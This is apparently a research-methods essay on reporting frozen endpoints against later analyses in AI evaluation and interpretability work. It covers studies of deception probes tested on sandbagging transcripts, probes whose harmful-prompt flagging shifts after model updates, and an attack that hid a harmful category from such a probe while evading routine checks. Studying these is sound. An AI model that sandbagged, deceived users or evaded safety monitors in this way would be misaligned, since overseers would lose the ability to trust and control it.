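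The extension's test had a false-positive rate of at most 5%, regardless of why it was added. Concluding that the reminder works if either test passed would have a false-positive rate of up to about 10%, so authors who add a test should say what they will conclude if the two disagree. The first test was also less firmly fixed in advance than the extension. Renor departed from the original plan for the first test, as the paper discloses, and fixed the final version only five minutes before saving the first results.

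Renor could have combined the two stages using e-values. Suppose Renor had chosen as the e-value, at the start, the likelihood ratio for the reminder winning three-quarters of the tasks on which the two versions of the agent differed, against winning half. The reminder won five of six such tasks in the first stage, which gives an e-value of 3.8, and one of seven in the second, which gives 0.023. The product is 0.09, far below the 20 needed to claim a benefit.

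Much of the disagreement between the stages could be noise. When Renor ran the agent without the reminder twice on the same 48 tasks, the outcome changed on nine of them. Each stage had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 17 or 18 points, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The 95% interval for all 98 tasks runs from a loss of 8.3 points to a gain of 6.3, so a modest effect in either direction remains possible.

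### Registering a test on the next language model

Many researchers now use language models to label their data, and they can rerun a released model as often as they like. A preregistered plan therefore does little to show that they hadn't already tried other prompts on the same model. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers settle their procedure on current models, register it with a rule for which future models are eligible, and run the confirmatory test on the first eligible model released afterwards. Because that model isn't available when they register, they can't have tuned their prompts to it.

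The idea was tested on two tasks with no effect to find. In one, models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020, before public chatbots, was written by AI. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. No one had tried to change these people's diets, so the second day should have had fewer calories about half the time.

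The study tested 20 models from four companies in 11 configurations of prompt and settings. A configuration counted as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day in at least 53% of the diary pairs. The study then checked whether the same configuration also succeeded on the next model released.

| | Reviews | Diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Successful hacks that could be checked on a later model | 23 | 44 |
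| Hacks that failed on the next model | 17 (74%) | 32 (73%) |
| 95% confidence interval for that share | 54% to 88% | 58% to 84% |

Fourteen of the models came out before Thomas and colleagues registered their study on 25 March 2026, and six came out later. The first eligible new model was xAI's Grok 4.20. Six of the seven configurations that had worked on the preceding model failed on Grok 4.20. This agrees with the earlier results, but seven cases are too few to estimate a rate.

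The diary result is less impressive than it looks because the threshold was low. A model that guessed at random would reach 53% in 31% of samples of 100, and 59% would be needed for significance in a one-sided test at the 0.05 level. Across the diary table, only 44 of 184 usable results (24%) reached 53%, and two reached 59%. After a successful hack, the next model reached 53% in 27% of cases, hardly more than the 24% overall. Most of these "hacks" therefore look like chance results that didn't recur, rather than prompts that exploited a weakness in one model.

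In the review task, 26% of hacks recurred on the next model, which is more than chance would suggest, since only about 12% of all results met the threshold. A researcher could exploit this by registering the configuration that looks most promising. When Thomas and colleagues simulated two such strategies, at least 60% of the hacks still failed on the next model.

The protocol takes less time than most replications. A researcher who registered on a random day during the study period would have waited a median of about ten days for the next eligible model. The protocol also didn't noticeably reduce power. When Thomas and colleagues resampled the diaries to create real effects, the next model detected them about as often as the original model did on a second attempt.

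Waiting for a newer model without registering a plan would not give the same protection. Four of the six later models still had at least one configuration that produced a false effect, and a researcher free to search could have found it.

However, repeating an analysis with a new model doesn't add new data. If the second day happened to be lower in 60 of the 100 chosen diary pairs, an accurate model would produce that count, and so would its successor. *norregel* (2026), a benchmark on numbers in Norwegian law, has a similar limit. Its second run, registered after the results of the first were known, used models chosen by a rule fixed beforehand but kept the same questions. Such a run can show that a result doesn't depend on one model, but testing whether it depends on the original questions requires new ones.

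## Frozen endpoints and later analyses in interpretability research

Interpretability researchers usually work with a released model, a public dataset and saved activations. These don't change, and researchers can reanalyse them as often as they like. Trying another layer or classifier may take only minutes, so readers have more reason than usual to ask what the researchers fixed in advance.

The studies below are recent preprints and forum posts, and several use very small models. Their findings about language models may not hold up, but their authors recorded unusually clearly what they froze and what they changed afterwards.

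### The choices in one probe study

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied probes that flag harmful prompts. A company might set a probe's threshold so that it flags 1% of harmless prompts, then replace the language model with a newer version without changing the probe. Shire and Kim measured how much the 1% rate would change. Their methods include several options at almost every step.

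| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | every second layer of Mistral-7B | 17 |
| Regularisation, which limits how closely the probe fits its training data | settings from 0.0001 to 1 | 8 |
| Tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads) | average over the whole prompt, average over the user's message, or the last position only | 3 |
| Threshold | set to flag 1% or 5% of harmless prompts | 2 |
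| Dataset | Aegis 2.0 or WildGuardMix | 2 |
| Random seed | five splits of the training prompts | 5 |

Multiplying these numbers gives 8,160 versions of the study. The table leaves out some choices, such as whether to use a linear probe or a small neural network, and whether the model reads raw text or text in its chat format.

Many versions of the analysis would give almost the same answer. But even if the errors of every pair of versions correlated at 0.8, a team that tested a useless probe in all 8,160 ways would get at least one p-value below 0.05 about half the time, the same rate as with fourteen independent tests.

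Shire and Kim protected themselves against much of this. They used only the old model to choose the layer and the regularisation, based on how well the probe ranked spare training prompts, and they averaged over the seeds.

Some options still changed the results. In the second phase of the study, which covered nine model updates, the main analysis averaged over the user's message. The share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled after two updates and at least halved after one. When Shire and Kim read only the last position, as a registered alternative, no update doubled the share, and one that had doubled it now at least halved it. They also selected the layer and regularisation separately for this alternative, so the choice of tokens may not fully explain the difference. Regularisation also affected a comparison of two ways to map the new model's activations back onto the old one's.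 One method did better in two of seven model pairs with the selected setting and in six of seven with the software's default.

Studies that use sparse autoencoders add further choices. A sparse autoencoder represents a model's activations as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one concept. They must choose the size of the dictionary and how to limit the number of active features. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) first tried a penalty that left about 565 features active at once, then switched to a method that fixed the number at 32.

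The choice of control can matter as much. The same researchers checked whether standard tests accept candidates with no real content. In one experiment, they fitted a map between the activations of two language models and accepted it if it predicted held-out activations well or if a similarity score called CKA was high. This test rejected all three of their original empty candidates. They judged those candidates too weak and added stronger ones, and in the final version the test accepted 12 of 20. The change helped the paper's thesis, so the count of 12 deserves little weight. The test's weakness is clear without that count, because CKA compares the two sets of activations without using the map, so a randomly rotated map gets exactly the same score as the right one.

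### A frozen test of which tokens to average

A study of deception probes, posted on a forum, directly examined the choice of tokens. Its author had earlier trained probes on role-playing transcripts from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and tested them on transcripts of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. In all five models, the probes tended to rank deceptive answers below honest ones, with AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273.

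One possible explanation was the difference in format. The role-playing transcripts are free dialogue, the sandbagging transcripts are structured multiple-choice answers, and each probe used an average over the whole response. In a follow-up, the author replaced every sandbagging response with a fixed sentence that gave only the selected answer, then compared a probe trained and tested on whole-response averages with one trained and tested on averages over the last four tokens.

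The author designed the analysis through exploratory work on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, open models from Meta and Google, and chose the four-token window by applying a selection rule to the Llama-3.1-8B data. The author then froze the endpoint before analysing a third model, Llama-3.2-3B, which had not been used in those choices. The endpoint was the change in AUROC under whole-response averaging minus the change under four-token averaging, with each change measured from the original responses to the template.

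| Tokens averaged | AUROC on original responses | AUROC on template | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |
| Whole response, after a later bug fix | 0.218 | 0.419 | +0.201 |
| Last four, after the same fix | 0.570 | 0.376 | −0.194 |

The endpoint was 0.400, with a 95% interval from 0.350 to 0.448 across 912 responses. The author gives no threshold for it, but the estimate is about 16 standard errors from zero, so any reasonable rule would have counted it as an effect. On the template, both probes still ranked honest answers above deceptive ones more often than not, so the result does not mean that either probe works.

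The endpoint of 0.400 is also less specific to the template than it seems. The two probes' AUROCs differed by 0.356 on the original responses and by only 0.043 on the template. A template that removed all useful information would have moved both AUROCs to 0.5 and produced an endpoint of 0.356, which is inside the reported interval. The real template did not remove everything, since both AUROCs stayed below 0.5, but a large part of the effect could still come from losing the original text rather than from an interaction between format and averaging.

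The author also knew one of the four AUROCs before the freeze, because the earlier study had tested the same Llama model and found 0.2207 for whole-response averaging on the original responses. An AUROC that low has much more room to rise than to fall, so the direction of the whole-response change was fairly predictable, though the four-token results were not.

After the main analysis, the author found a bug. Some training transcripts contained the beginning of an assistant's reply, and the code started a new message where it should have continued that reply. This could have changed the activations used to train both probes. The author first reproduced the saved activations, then corrected the code. With the same 287 training examples and 912 test examples, the endpoint became 0.395.

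This correction is a sensitivity analysis in the strict sense because it keeps the estimand and repairs one step of the calculation. The bug justified the correction regardless of the result, and the author had few repairs to choose from. The author labelled the correction post hoc and kept 0.400 as the main result. Readers can therefore be fairly confident that the bug did not create the difference, although some records of the original run were missing and the author could not verify every detail.

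Because it comes from the same responses and the same model, the corrected figure adds almost nothing as a replication. It also leaves the study's main limits in place:

- The window came from one Llama model and the test used another. On Gemma, the template had barely changed the whole-response AUROC in exploratory work.
- The author tried only one template, which always put the answer near the end.
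- The interval allows for a different sample of test responses but not for retraining the probes.
- A score based only on which dataset a question came from reached 0.946. The pattern did appear within each dataset, but one dataset had only 21 deceptive examples and another only 29 honest ones.

### Two predictions that failed

Another forum post describes predictions about what small language models represent. Its author proposed the "N-criterion", under which a model's internal state contains a feature if and only if predicting the next token requires that feature. To test for a feature, the author trained one probe on a trained model and another on an untrained copy, then compared their scores. The study covered seven kinds of data, including Othello games and Bach's music, with models of at most 13 million parameters. For two of the seven, the author committed numerical predictions to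 a public repository before training the models.

The first concerned mazes. Choosing the next step requires the current position and the goal but not the starting position, so the N-criterion implied that the model would not keep track of where it started. The frozen prediction was that the trained model's probe would score at most 0.10 higher than the untrained model's. The probes scored 0.20 and 0.05, a gap of 0.152, so the prediction failed.

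The author then weakened the hypothesis to allow that the model might also copy features of its input forward whether it needs them or not, which the author called "carry-through". A useless feature should then still be absent if the model would have to calculate it. The author tested this on logs of requests to a NASA web server, predicting that the model would represent the size of the first request in a session, which is part of the input, but not a running count of large responses, which it would have to add up. The first prediction held, with a gap of 0.168. The second failed because the gap for the running count was 0.29, and the limit was again 0.10.

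A confounder might have explained that failure. The count rises as a session goes on, so a probe could estimate it from position alone, and training makes a model represent position more precisely. The author therefore added two controls after seeing the result. One compared only cases at the same position, and the other removed what position could predict. Even under the stricter control, the gap was 0.22.

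The author calls this unplanned control "load-bearing", and it deserves considerable weight because it answered an obvious objection and could easily have come out the other way. The author had reason to want the gap to shrink below 0.10, which would have rescued their hypothesis, but the control strengthened the negative result instead.

The evidence for carry-through is weaker than the author's tally suggests. The post reports two successes in two advance tests, but one of them, the maze result, prompted the idea, so only the web-server result was a prediction. Elsewhere, the author gives carry-through roughly a 40% chance of surviving the next determined attempt to refute it, which seems about right for a hypothesis with one success on tiny models.

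### Changing the measure after a failure

In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) kept their theory but changed the measure after a registered test failed. They studied absorption, in which a sparse autoencoder uses one shared feature for a family of concepts, such as fruit, instead of separate features for apple, banana and pear.

Their theory compares two costs. Suppose k members of a family are active, each active feature costs λ, and α measures how far each member differs from the family's shared direction. Separate features cost λk and lose no information. One shared feature costs λ, plus an error of α²k. Sharing is cheaper when λ is above

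α²k / (k − 1)

Families with a higher threshold should therefore show less absorption.

The registered test used 50 families from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and Pythia-160m, a small open language model. Zhang and colleagues measured absorption by how often the same feature responded most strongly to a family's members. Under the plan, a correlation of −0.6 or lower between threshold and absorption would pass, and one above −0.3 would falsify the prediction. The correlation was +0.41, which falsified the prediction and had the opposite sign. Tests with other layers and other ways of estimating the family direction gave correlations from −0.35 to +0.46, none low enough to pass.

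Family size probably explains why the correlation had the wrong sign. A feature in a family of four is more likely to win by chance than one in a family of ten. The test's formula also gave small families higher thresholds, because it used family size instead of the number of active members. Both effects push the correlation upwards. However, adjusting for family size only reduced the correlation to +0.14 and did not reveal the predicted negative correlation.

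Zhang and colleagues then developed another measure, which compares the autoencoder's dictionary with the shared direction and with individual members' directions. The correlations were −0.681 at layer 6 and −0.933 at layer 11 on the families they used to develop it. They froze the measure and the filtering rules, then tested them on new families that excluded the earlier parent concepts. The correlations were −0.605 across 75 families at layer 6 and −0.914 across 41 at layer 11. None of 500 random regroupings of the words matched either result (p = 0.002).

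The holdout result is confirmatory evidence for the new measure. The original search cannot explain it, even though the whole study took under two hours on one graphics processor and more measures would have been easy to try. The layer 6 correlation is clearly negative, since sampling error with 75 families is roughly 0.15 either way.

The later result does not reverse the failed one, because the new measure estimates a different quantity. The registered test measured which features respond to particular words, whereas the later one measured how directions are arranged in the dictionary. The theory arguably concerns the dictionary more directly, but the researchers stressed this after the registered test failed. They also used the same model and the same public autoencoders for both sets of families, and a different version of the measure at each layer. The holdout would not reveal a fault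 common to all the families.

Zhang and colleagues accurately call the original result a "preregistered falsification" and the holdout a confirmatory test. They also acknowledge that their checks only partly distinguish a bad measure from a theory that does not apply to real autoencoders. But their abstract gives only the later correlations, so someone who reads no further will not learn that the registered endpoint failed.

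### Revising the method after a success

Changes after a success can be just as hard to interpret. Researchers often name a sparse autoencoder feature after the token most strongly associated with it. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* reports a test of whether removing such a feature harmed the model's predictions of that token more than its other predictions.

They committed a specification on 1 September 2026, before the first run with matched controls. Their endpoint was the share of strongly associated features that passed this removal test, minus the share of similarly active control features that passed. Under the specification, they would withdraw the claim if the confidence interval included zero.

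In the first run, 46% of 600 selected features passed, compared with 7% of controls, a difference of 0.39. Once they knew this, the researchers made seven changes:

- They split the data in three, so that they named a feature on one part and tested it on another.
- They named features after the next token instead of the token at which the feature fired.
- They removed only the feature's own contribution, where they had previously erased its whole direction.
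- They calculated the standard error from sequences instead of individual tokens.
- They used three controls per feature instead of one, and matched them more closely.
- They changed how the confidence interval allowed for sampling error.
- They left out features whose token was too rare in the test data, as the specification required.

The revised difference was 0.45, with an interval from 0.29 to 0.58. The passing shares were 45% for selected features and 0.5% for controls.

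The first run already favoured the claim, so these changes were not needed to save it. If related features widened the first run's interval as much as they widened the revised one, it would have run from about 0.26 to 0.52, well clear of the retraction condition. Several changes also improved the test, especially using separate data to name features and to judge them. But seven things changed at once, so readers should not treat the rise from 0.39 to 0.45 as a finding. Even the first run departed from the specification in one way, by using a simpler rule to decide whether a feature had passed.

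The paper's broader message is that many apparently meaningful features fail the removal test. That depends on the 45% pass rate, which had no frozen threshold and is much less stable than the difference. The pass rate falls to 31% if the features left out for lack of data count as failures. (Most of those features shared a single token, the "send" in "Townsend", which appeared in only one article.) The pass rate rises to 70% if a feature can pass either by removal or by artificial activation.

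The removal test can also miss real effects. At one layer of the larger model, Pythia-410m, it detected only 7% of directions chosen because they should affect the relevant token. In the smaller model, it detected 90% of such directions, and 40% of the selected features passed the test. The evidence that these features do better than controls is therefore strong, but the share that lack the proposed effect is uncertain.

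The main text gives the revised figures, and an appendix describes the first run and every later change. Readers have to check both to see that the claim passed its test before the revisions.

### Long lists of predictions

Some researchers register dozens of predictions. Shire and Kim list 137 entries, of which 69 held, 24 failed, five were not supported and three were refuted. Another six were withdrawn, undefined or inconclusive, and 30 contained no prediction.

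The totals are weak evidence of how well Shire and Kim's theory did. By their own later classification, 17 of the 69 successes were mathematical identities or routine checks. Without such entries, 52 of 82 predictions held. At least 16 of the 24 failures came from predicting a larger effect than the data showed. Shire and Kim also disclose that they used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to draft the predictions, so a long registry may not have taken much work. They registered predictions by committing them to their own repository, which was private at the time. For 83 of the 88 registered predictions behind the paper's claims, the commit came before the recorded time of the result.

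The label on each result is more useful than the totals. In the study's most striking finding, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12% after one update, while the probe's AUROC fell by only 0.0058. Shire and Kim label their main comparison of updates "descriptive" because they wrote its classification rule after all the scores existed. That does little to weaken this example, since a fifteenfold rise counts as serious whether the cut-off is a doubling or a tripling. But some updates were close to the cut-off, so the number that count as serious depends on where it was set.

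A frozen prediction in the same paper shows how a later analysis can properly weaken a success. Shire and Kim tested whether changes in the mean and spread of harmless prompts' scores explained the change in how many of those prompts the probe flagged. Their endpoint required a simple model based on the mean and spread to come within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in at least 80% of 63 cases. It did so in 57 (90%).

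But the rate had barely moved in 41 of the 63 cases, so a model that always predicted no change would have scored 65%. Shire and Kim checked the other 22 cases after seeing the results, and their model succeeded in 17, or 77%. They say this is below the 80% threshold, which applied only to the full set. The check deserves more attention than its post-hoc label might suggest, because it covers the cases that matter most and makes their result look worse.

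The evidence for their proposed defence against attacks is weaker. They had predicted that no attacker who controlled a model update could hide one category of harmful prompts from the probe while evading two routine checks. The attack succeeded for one of three categories, in three of five training runs, which refuted the prediction. They then designed a further check that rescores a secret set of labelled harmful prompts. It caught all eight cases in which the stronger attack had hidden a category, with no false alarms in 603 clean comparisons. But they had set its threshold to avoid false alarms in those comparisons, and no attacker had tried to evade it. The result is a good reason to test the check against a new attack.

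Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, tested separate predictions for each of five language models. They studied calculations in which a model writes one wrong plus or minus sign but does the rest of the arithmetic correctly. They used 1,000 cases to identify the layers that contributed most to the sign and a direction in the activations that pushed it towards minus. They froze these targets and the passing thresholds for each model, then scored 2,253 new cases. The models passed 23 of the 29 registered checks.

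On Llama-3.3-70B, subtracting the direction corrected 13 of 14 wrongly written minus signs in integration by parts. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 66% to almost 100%. It broke none of 72 correct plus signs but broke correct minus signs, so subtracting the direction seems to push the model away from writing minus, whether or not minus is right.

The held-out results are confirmatory evidence for these interventions. But many of the paper's figures pool the new cases with the 1,000 used to choose the layers, which tends to exaggerate the importance of those layers. Agarwal and colleagues also report held-out scores separately, and those are a better guide to how much each layer matters.

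Their title is based mainly on one exception, Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter model Phi-4. The sign appeared in its late layers as clearly as in the other models, but the same intervention changed almost nothing. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the sign being written redundantly across about 15 layers. One counterexample is enough to show that finding where a model makes a decision does not guarantee control over it. It is much weaker evidence that redundancy is the reason. They could test that explanation by predicting, before intervening on new models, in which ones the intervention will have little effect.

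## How to report a frozen result and a later analysis together

Most of these interpretability papers include the information a reader needs, but several spread it across the abstract, the main text and an appendix. A fixed order of reporting makes it easier to find.

In *Best Laid Plans*, a guide for psychologists, Willroth and Atherton argue that preregistration is still useful when researchers deviate from their plans, provided they document the deviations well. They propose a standard way to do this, based partly on a survey of 34 journal editors, because most psychologists report deviations unsystematically or not at all.

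Medicine has a broader standard, the *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which lists 30 items that every report of a randomised trial should contain. Authors must report important changes made after the trial began, including any unplanned outcomes or analyses, and give the reason. They must also say which additional analyses they planned and which were post hoc, and discuss the number of analyses as a limitation where it matters. A review of 16,604 trials found that journals endorsing earlier versions of CONSORT published more complete reports on 25 of 27 items, though Hopewell and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove endorsement was the cause.

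CONSORT is a minimum. Its checklist doesn't ask what the authors had seen when they made a change, or for the result both ways. Authors with a frozen endpoint should go further:

1. State the frozen result first, exactly as the plan defined it.
2. Date each amendment and say which outcomes the team had seen by then.
3. Give the reason for the change.
4. Count every post-hoc analysis, including those that found nothing.
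5. Show the result with and without the change.
6. Limit the claim to what each result can support.

### The frozen result comes first

The order matters most when the later analysis gives a clearer answer. In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) followed ten series of chat models through preference training, which teaches a model to favour some replies over others. Their abstract reports that in all ten, this training favoured matching a user's British or Australian spelling over matching African American English or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore.

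That finding comes from a test they added after registering their plan. The registered analysis pointed the same way in nine of the ten series, but its confidence interval excluded zero in only two. Its pooled estimate was 0.006 (interval −0.030 to 0.041), whereas the added test gave 0.020 (interval 0.014 to 0.027).

The added test may well be the better one. It compares replies to the same request, while the registered model had only four varieties from which to estimate how much varieties differ. But the count of ten out of ten depends on adjusting for how probable each reply was before the training, and without that adjustment the count is nine. The authors disclose all this in the main text, but only after giving the favourable result. Readers should learn first that the registered analysis was inconclusive, and then why the authors prefer another.

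A frozen verdict should also stay visible after an amendment overturns it. In *Falsification, Not Exposure*, İşcan (2026) tested which kinds of feedback help small language models repair programs that failed their tests. The plan included an automatic audit to catch outputs copied from an earlier run. The audit flagged 34 of 7,000 records, which meant it had failed under the frozen rule.

İşcan found that the matching outputs came from identical prompts but different random seeds, so the model had written the same program twice. He changed the rule so that identical outputs no longer counted as a failure but reused seeds still did. One table in the paper shows the original failure, the dated amendment and the pass under the new rule. The explanation is convincing, but İşcan still warns that a pass under an amended plan is weaker evidence than one under the original plan.

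### Dates, knowledge and reasons

Kou and colleagues froze their plan at 02:51 Hong Kong time on 1 October 2026, before the main run had produced any output. They released the plan with a log of deviations, and their paper lists eight. Some entries include the timing of the change, such as the bug fixes the team made to its dialect detectors before any main run. The timing is missing from others, such as the use of 287 requests instead of the planned 300. That change is probably harmless, but readers can't tell from the entry alone whether the team had seen any results when it made the change.

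They are more forthcoming about their most important deviation, an extra training condition. They intended to add it only if an earlier condition had shown some effect, but they disclose that they can't verify whether they checked for one before starting the new runs. This disclosure is more useful than confidently stating a date without a record to support it.

A log entry needs only a few fields. This one is for the invented probe study, whose plan had no rule for answers that break off halfway.

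| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Plan | Score every held-out answer |
| Change | Drop the tenth of answers that break off halfway |
| Date | 12 May 2026 |
| What the team had seen | The AUROC on all answers |
| Reason | Incomplete answers may contain no deception to detect |
| Result under the plan | AUROC 0.53, p = 0.16 |
| Result after the change | AUROC 0.54, p = 0.10 |

Authors are most likely to leave out the fourth field. Without it, "We dropped incomplete answers on 12 May" sounds like routine cleaning, even though the team already had the disappointing score.

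### A status for every analysis

With many analyses, a single table can record the timing of each. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, asked whether language models compute intermediate values that they never write down, such as a sum within a longer calculation. An appendix gives the status and outcome of every analysis. These are the main labels:

| Label | What Merin fixed, and when | What remained open |
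|---|---|---|
| Pre-registered | Thresholds and possible verdicts, in a dated record before the run | Anything the record left vague |
| Exploratory | A decision rule in the code before the data, but no frozen plan | Later changes to the code or the question |
| Post hoc, rule before running | How to read the result, before seeing it | Which analysis to run |
| Post hoc, no rule | Nothing in advance | Which analysis to run and how to read it |
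| Pilot | No decision rule, because the run served to design a later study | Everything, so it can't support a verdict |

The distinction between the two post-hoc labels is worth copying. Writing a rule before running a late analysis stops the author from deciding afterwards what counts as success, although the author still chose the analysis after seeing the original result. In one such analysis, Merin ranked 31 combinations of the numbers in a problem by how well each could be read from the model's activations. The sum that the model was supposed to compute came first in one ranking and second in another. Under Merin's rule, this result weakened the claim, though without a rule an author could easily have presented it as support.

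For another test, Merin wrote the rule after learning the estimates, and all six cases passed. A later preregistered check on synthetic data showed that the test couldn't distinguish a computed value from a general mixture of the inputs. The status column shows readers why the six passes deserved little weight even before that check.

The label "Pre-registered" can need a qualification too. Merin preregistered two studies of computed values. The first had a margin of 0.118, below its bar of 0.15. Merin then set a bar of 0.025 for the second, and the word problems in that study passed it but would have failed the old one. The entry for the second study therefore includes a note that Merin set its bar after the first study, and the outcome column shows the verdict under both bars.

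### Counting what the authors looked at

A status table gives the number of analyses only if it lists all of them. Authors should report both how many analyses they ran and how many similar ones they could have run.

İşcan reports that an earlier experiment compared five kinds of prompt, which allowed ten pairwise comparisons, and that he looked at five of them. Two unplanned comparisons had p-values of 0.0025 and 0.0020. Multiplied by ten, as if he had looked at every pair, these become 0.025 and 0.020, which are still below 0.05. He nevertheless treated both results as leads and registered a new test of each, allowing himself only one attempt.

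Both effects were exactly their original size, a net gain of 18 solved cases out of 290. The new test used fresh outputs but the same cases, so it shows that the first result didn't depend on lucky outputs, but not that the cases were typical. On 60 other cases, each effect shrank to a net gain of one, though a sample that small could easily miss a real effect.

### The result with and without the change

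Reporting a result both as planned and as actually calculated can settle whether a deviation matters. Kou and colleagues had planned to calculate their confidence intervals by resampling requests within each type of task, but they resampled across all types instead. When they repeated the calculation as planned, the intervals were between 0.93 and 1.02 times as wide and all ten adjusted estimates stayed above zero, so readers can ignore the change. The forum study of deception probes also reported its result with and without a bug fix.

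Sometimes a later analysis answers a new question, and readers can then misinterpret the two results side by side unless the authors say so. Kou and colleagues predicted that models would match users steadily more as they were trained on more added examples in which the preferred reply matched the user's dialect. They measured matching on a scale where 0 means that replies don't adapt at all and 1 means that they differ as much as the users' requests do. At 20,000 added examples, the largest number in the plan, matching was only 0.001 higher than in a control (interval −0.002 to 0.004). They then tried 60,000 and found a rise of 0.043 (interval 0.032 to 0.058).

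The later result is good evidence of an effect at the added dose, since matching rose in all four training runs, but it doesn't support the prediction of a steady rise. The paper's table of predictions records in one entry that the prediction had no support at the planned doses and that an effect appeared only at the added dose. The table also lists predictions that failed and one that the team never tested.

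### Limiting the claim

İşcan states that his post-hoc analyses create no new confirmatory claim, and one of them shows why this restriction is useful. Over all 290 cases, showing the model its failed program with the test results worked no better than asking it to start over. But in the 109 cases where the failed program had passed at least a third of its tests, the model solved a net ten more with the feedback than with a fresh start (p = 0.015).

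A follow-up with fresh outputs on 69 such cases found a net gain of six (p = 0.07), and İşcan concludes that the finding did not replicate. That conclusion is too strong for the comparison with starting afresh, where the gain was 9.2 percentage points in the first analysis and 8.7 in the second. The comparison with a placebo, which replaced the test results with generic advice in the same format, is more damaging. Real feedback led to a net gain of one case over the placebo, so there was little sign that the content of the feedback was responsible for the gain. The follow-up was not preregistered either, as İşcan acknowledges.

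Authors can also restrict their wording before they see results. İşcan's plan allowed an unqualified recommendation only if no more than 2% of cases were solved by the rejected method and not by the other. Starting afresh did better than showing the model its failed code without test results, but seven of the 290 cases (2.4%) were solved only when the model saw the failed code. He therefore could not recommend always discarding failed code, even though the comparison was statistically significant. The limit is somewhat arbitrary, since two fewer cases would have met it, but he could not change it after seeing the result.

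Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, say that the strength of a claim should depend on how much outsiders can verify. At the lowest level, authors disclose what they did. At the next, they share the plan, data and code. Above that, an independent party confirms that the code produces the reported numbers and that the registration was complete before data collection. The guidelines cover experiments on people who use AI, but the principle applies equally to a probe study whose only record is a private repository.

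### A model results paragraph

The team in the invented probe study could write:

> The preregistered test did not show that the probe detects deception (AUROC 0.53, 95% interval 0.47 to 0.59, one-sided p = 0.16). After seeing this result, we ran 20 analyses on the same transcripts between 12 and 16 May 2026 to learn whether the test or the probe was at fault. Two used the registered probe. Accounting for correlation between answers from the same conversation left the AUROC at 0.53 (p = 0.20), and dropping answers that broke off halfway gave 0.54 (p = 0.10). The other 18 tested different probes. One, on layer 12, reached 0.57 (p = 0.01, or 0.20 after correction for 20 tests). The remaining 17 scored between 0.46 and 0.54, and none was statistically significant. The appendix gives every result. We have no confirmatory evidence that the registered probe or the layer-12 probe detects deception,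 and we will test the layer-12 probe unchanged on new transcripts.

The correction is probably too strict, because the variants share transcripts. If the team reports the 0.57 in the abstract, it should also report the failed test and the 20 attempts there. It could write, "The preregistered test failed; one of 20 later variants passed and needs testing on new data." The team should avoid calling the later figure "corrected" or "improved", because either word implies that it replaces the first.

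### When the later analysis concerns a hazard

If the team's unplanned analysis suggests that a language model deceives users, waiting for a new preregistered test could be dangerous. That danger justifies a lower threshold for acting, but it doesn't justify a lower standard of evidence.

Reporting standards for trials treat unexpected harms differently from unexpected benefits. Under CONSORT 2025, authors should define their planned outcomes and also report all harms or unintended events in each group, whether or not anyone planned to look for them. According to *Side-effects of mdma-assisted psychotherapy*, a review of eight trials, CONSORT Harms 2022, an extension of the earlier standard, calls for authors to describe whether and how they identified unplanned outcomes, including how they selected them. Investigators therefore can't leave out a harm because it was unplanned, but reporting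 it doesn't show that the treatment caused it.

Many trials fall short of this standard. *Assessment of Harms Reporting Quality in Randomized Controlled Trials of Aesthetic Rhinoplasty* found that only 14 of 58 trials adequately defined their planned outcomes for benefits and harms. In the other 44, readers may be unable to tell whether the investigators had planned to measure a reported harm.

The threshold for acting comes from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Suppose that missing a real hazard costs nine units and investigating a false alarm costs one. If the probability of the hazard is p, doing nothing has an expected cost of 9p, and investigating has an expected cost of 1 − p. Investigating is cheaper when

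9p > 1 − p

which means when p is above 0.10. This assumes that an investigation always catches a real hazard in time. If it catches only half of them, the threshold rises to about 0.18.

Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its model deceives customers when selling to them. It runs a planned test that would detect such deception 80% of the time and gives a false alarm 5% of the time.

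| | The planned test finds nothing | The planned test finds deception |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the hazard after the test | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Later post-hoc result | A warning, three times as probable if the hazard is real | A reassurance, three times as probable if it is not |
| Probability after that result | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| Decision at a threshold of 0.10 | Investigate | Investigate |

The two post-hoc results are equally strong evidence, but only the warning changes the decision. To lower the probability from 0.80 to below 0.10, a reassuring result would have to be more than 36 times as probable without the hazard as with it, and few analyses chosen after seeing the data provide evidence nearly that strong.

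Weak reassurance can still be useful. If the company had run no planned test and started at 0.20, the same reassurance would have lowered the probability to 0.08, and the company could reasonably have stopped there. Reassurance is least likely to change the decision when earlier evidence already points to a hazard, which is also when a company has the most reason to look for reassurance.

Different actions need different thresholds. If postponing the model's release without good cause means a loss of three units, the company should postpone only when the probability is above 0.25. A probability of 0.14 justifies an investigation but not a delay. In either case, the company should describe the finding as a weak, unplanned warning. If it writes that it "found deception" because the stakes are high, readers who face different losses will misjudge the evidence.

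### Does this invite false alarms?

A critic could object that this is a double standard. Anyone who wants to stop a product can search its test data until something alarming turns up, and then demand action on evidence that nobody would accept for a benefit. The danger is real, because a harmless model given 20 independent checks will probably set off at least one false alarm, just as at least one of 20 useless probe variants will probably pass.

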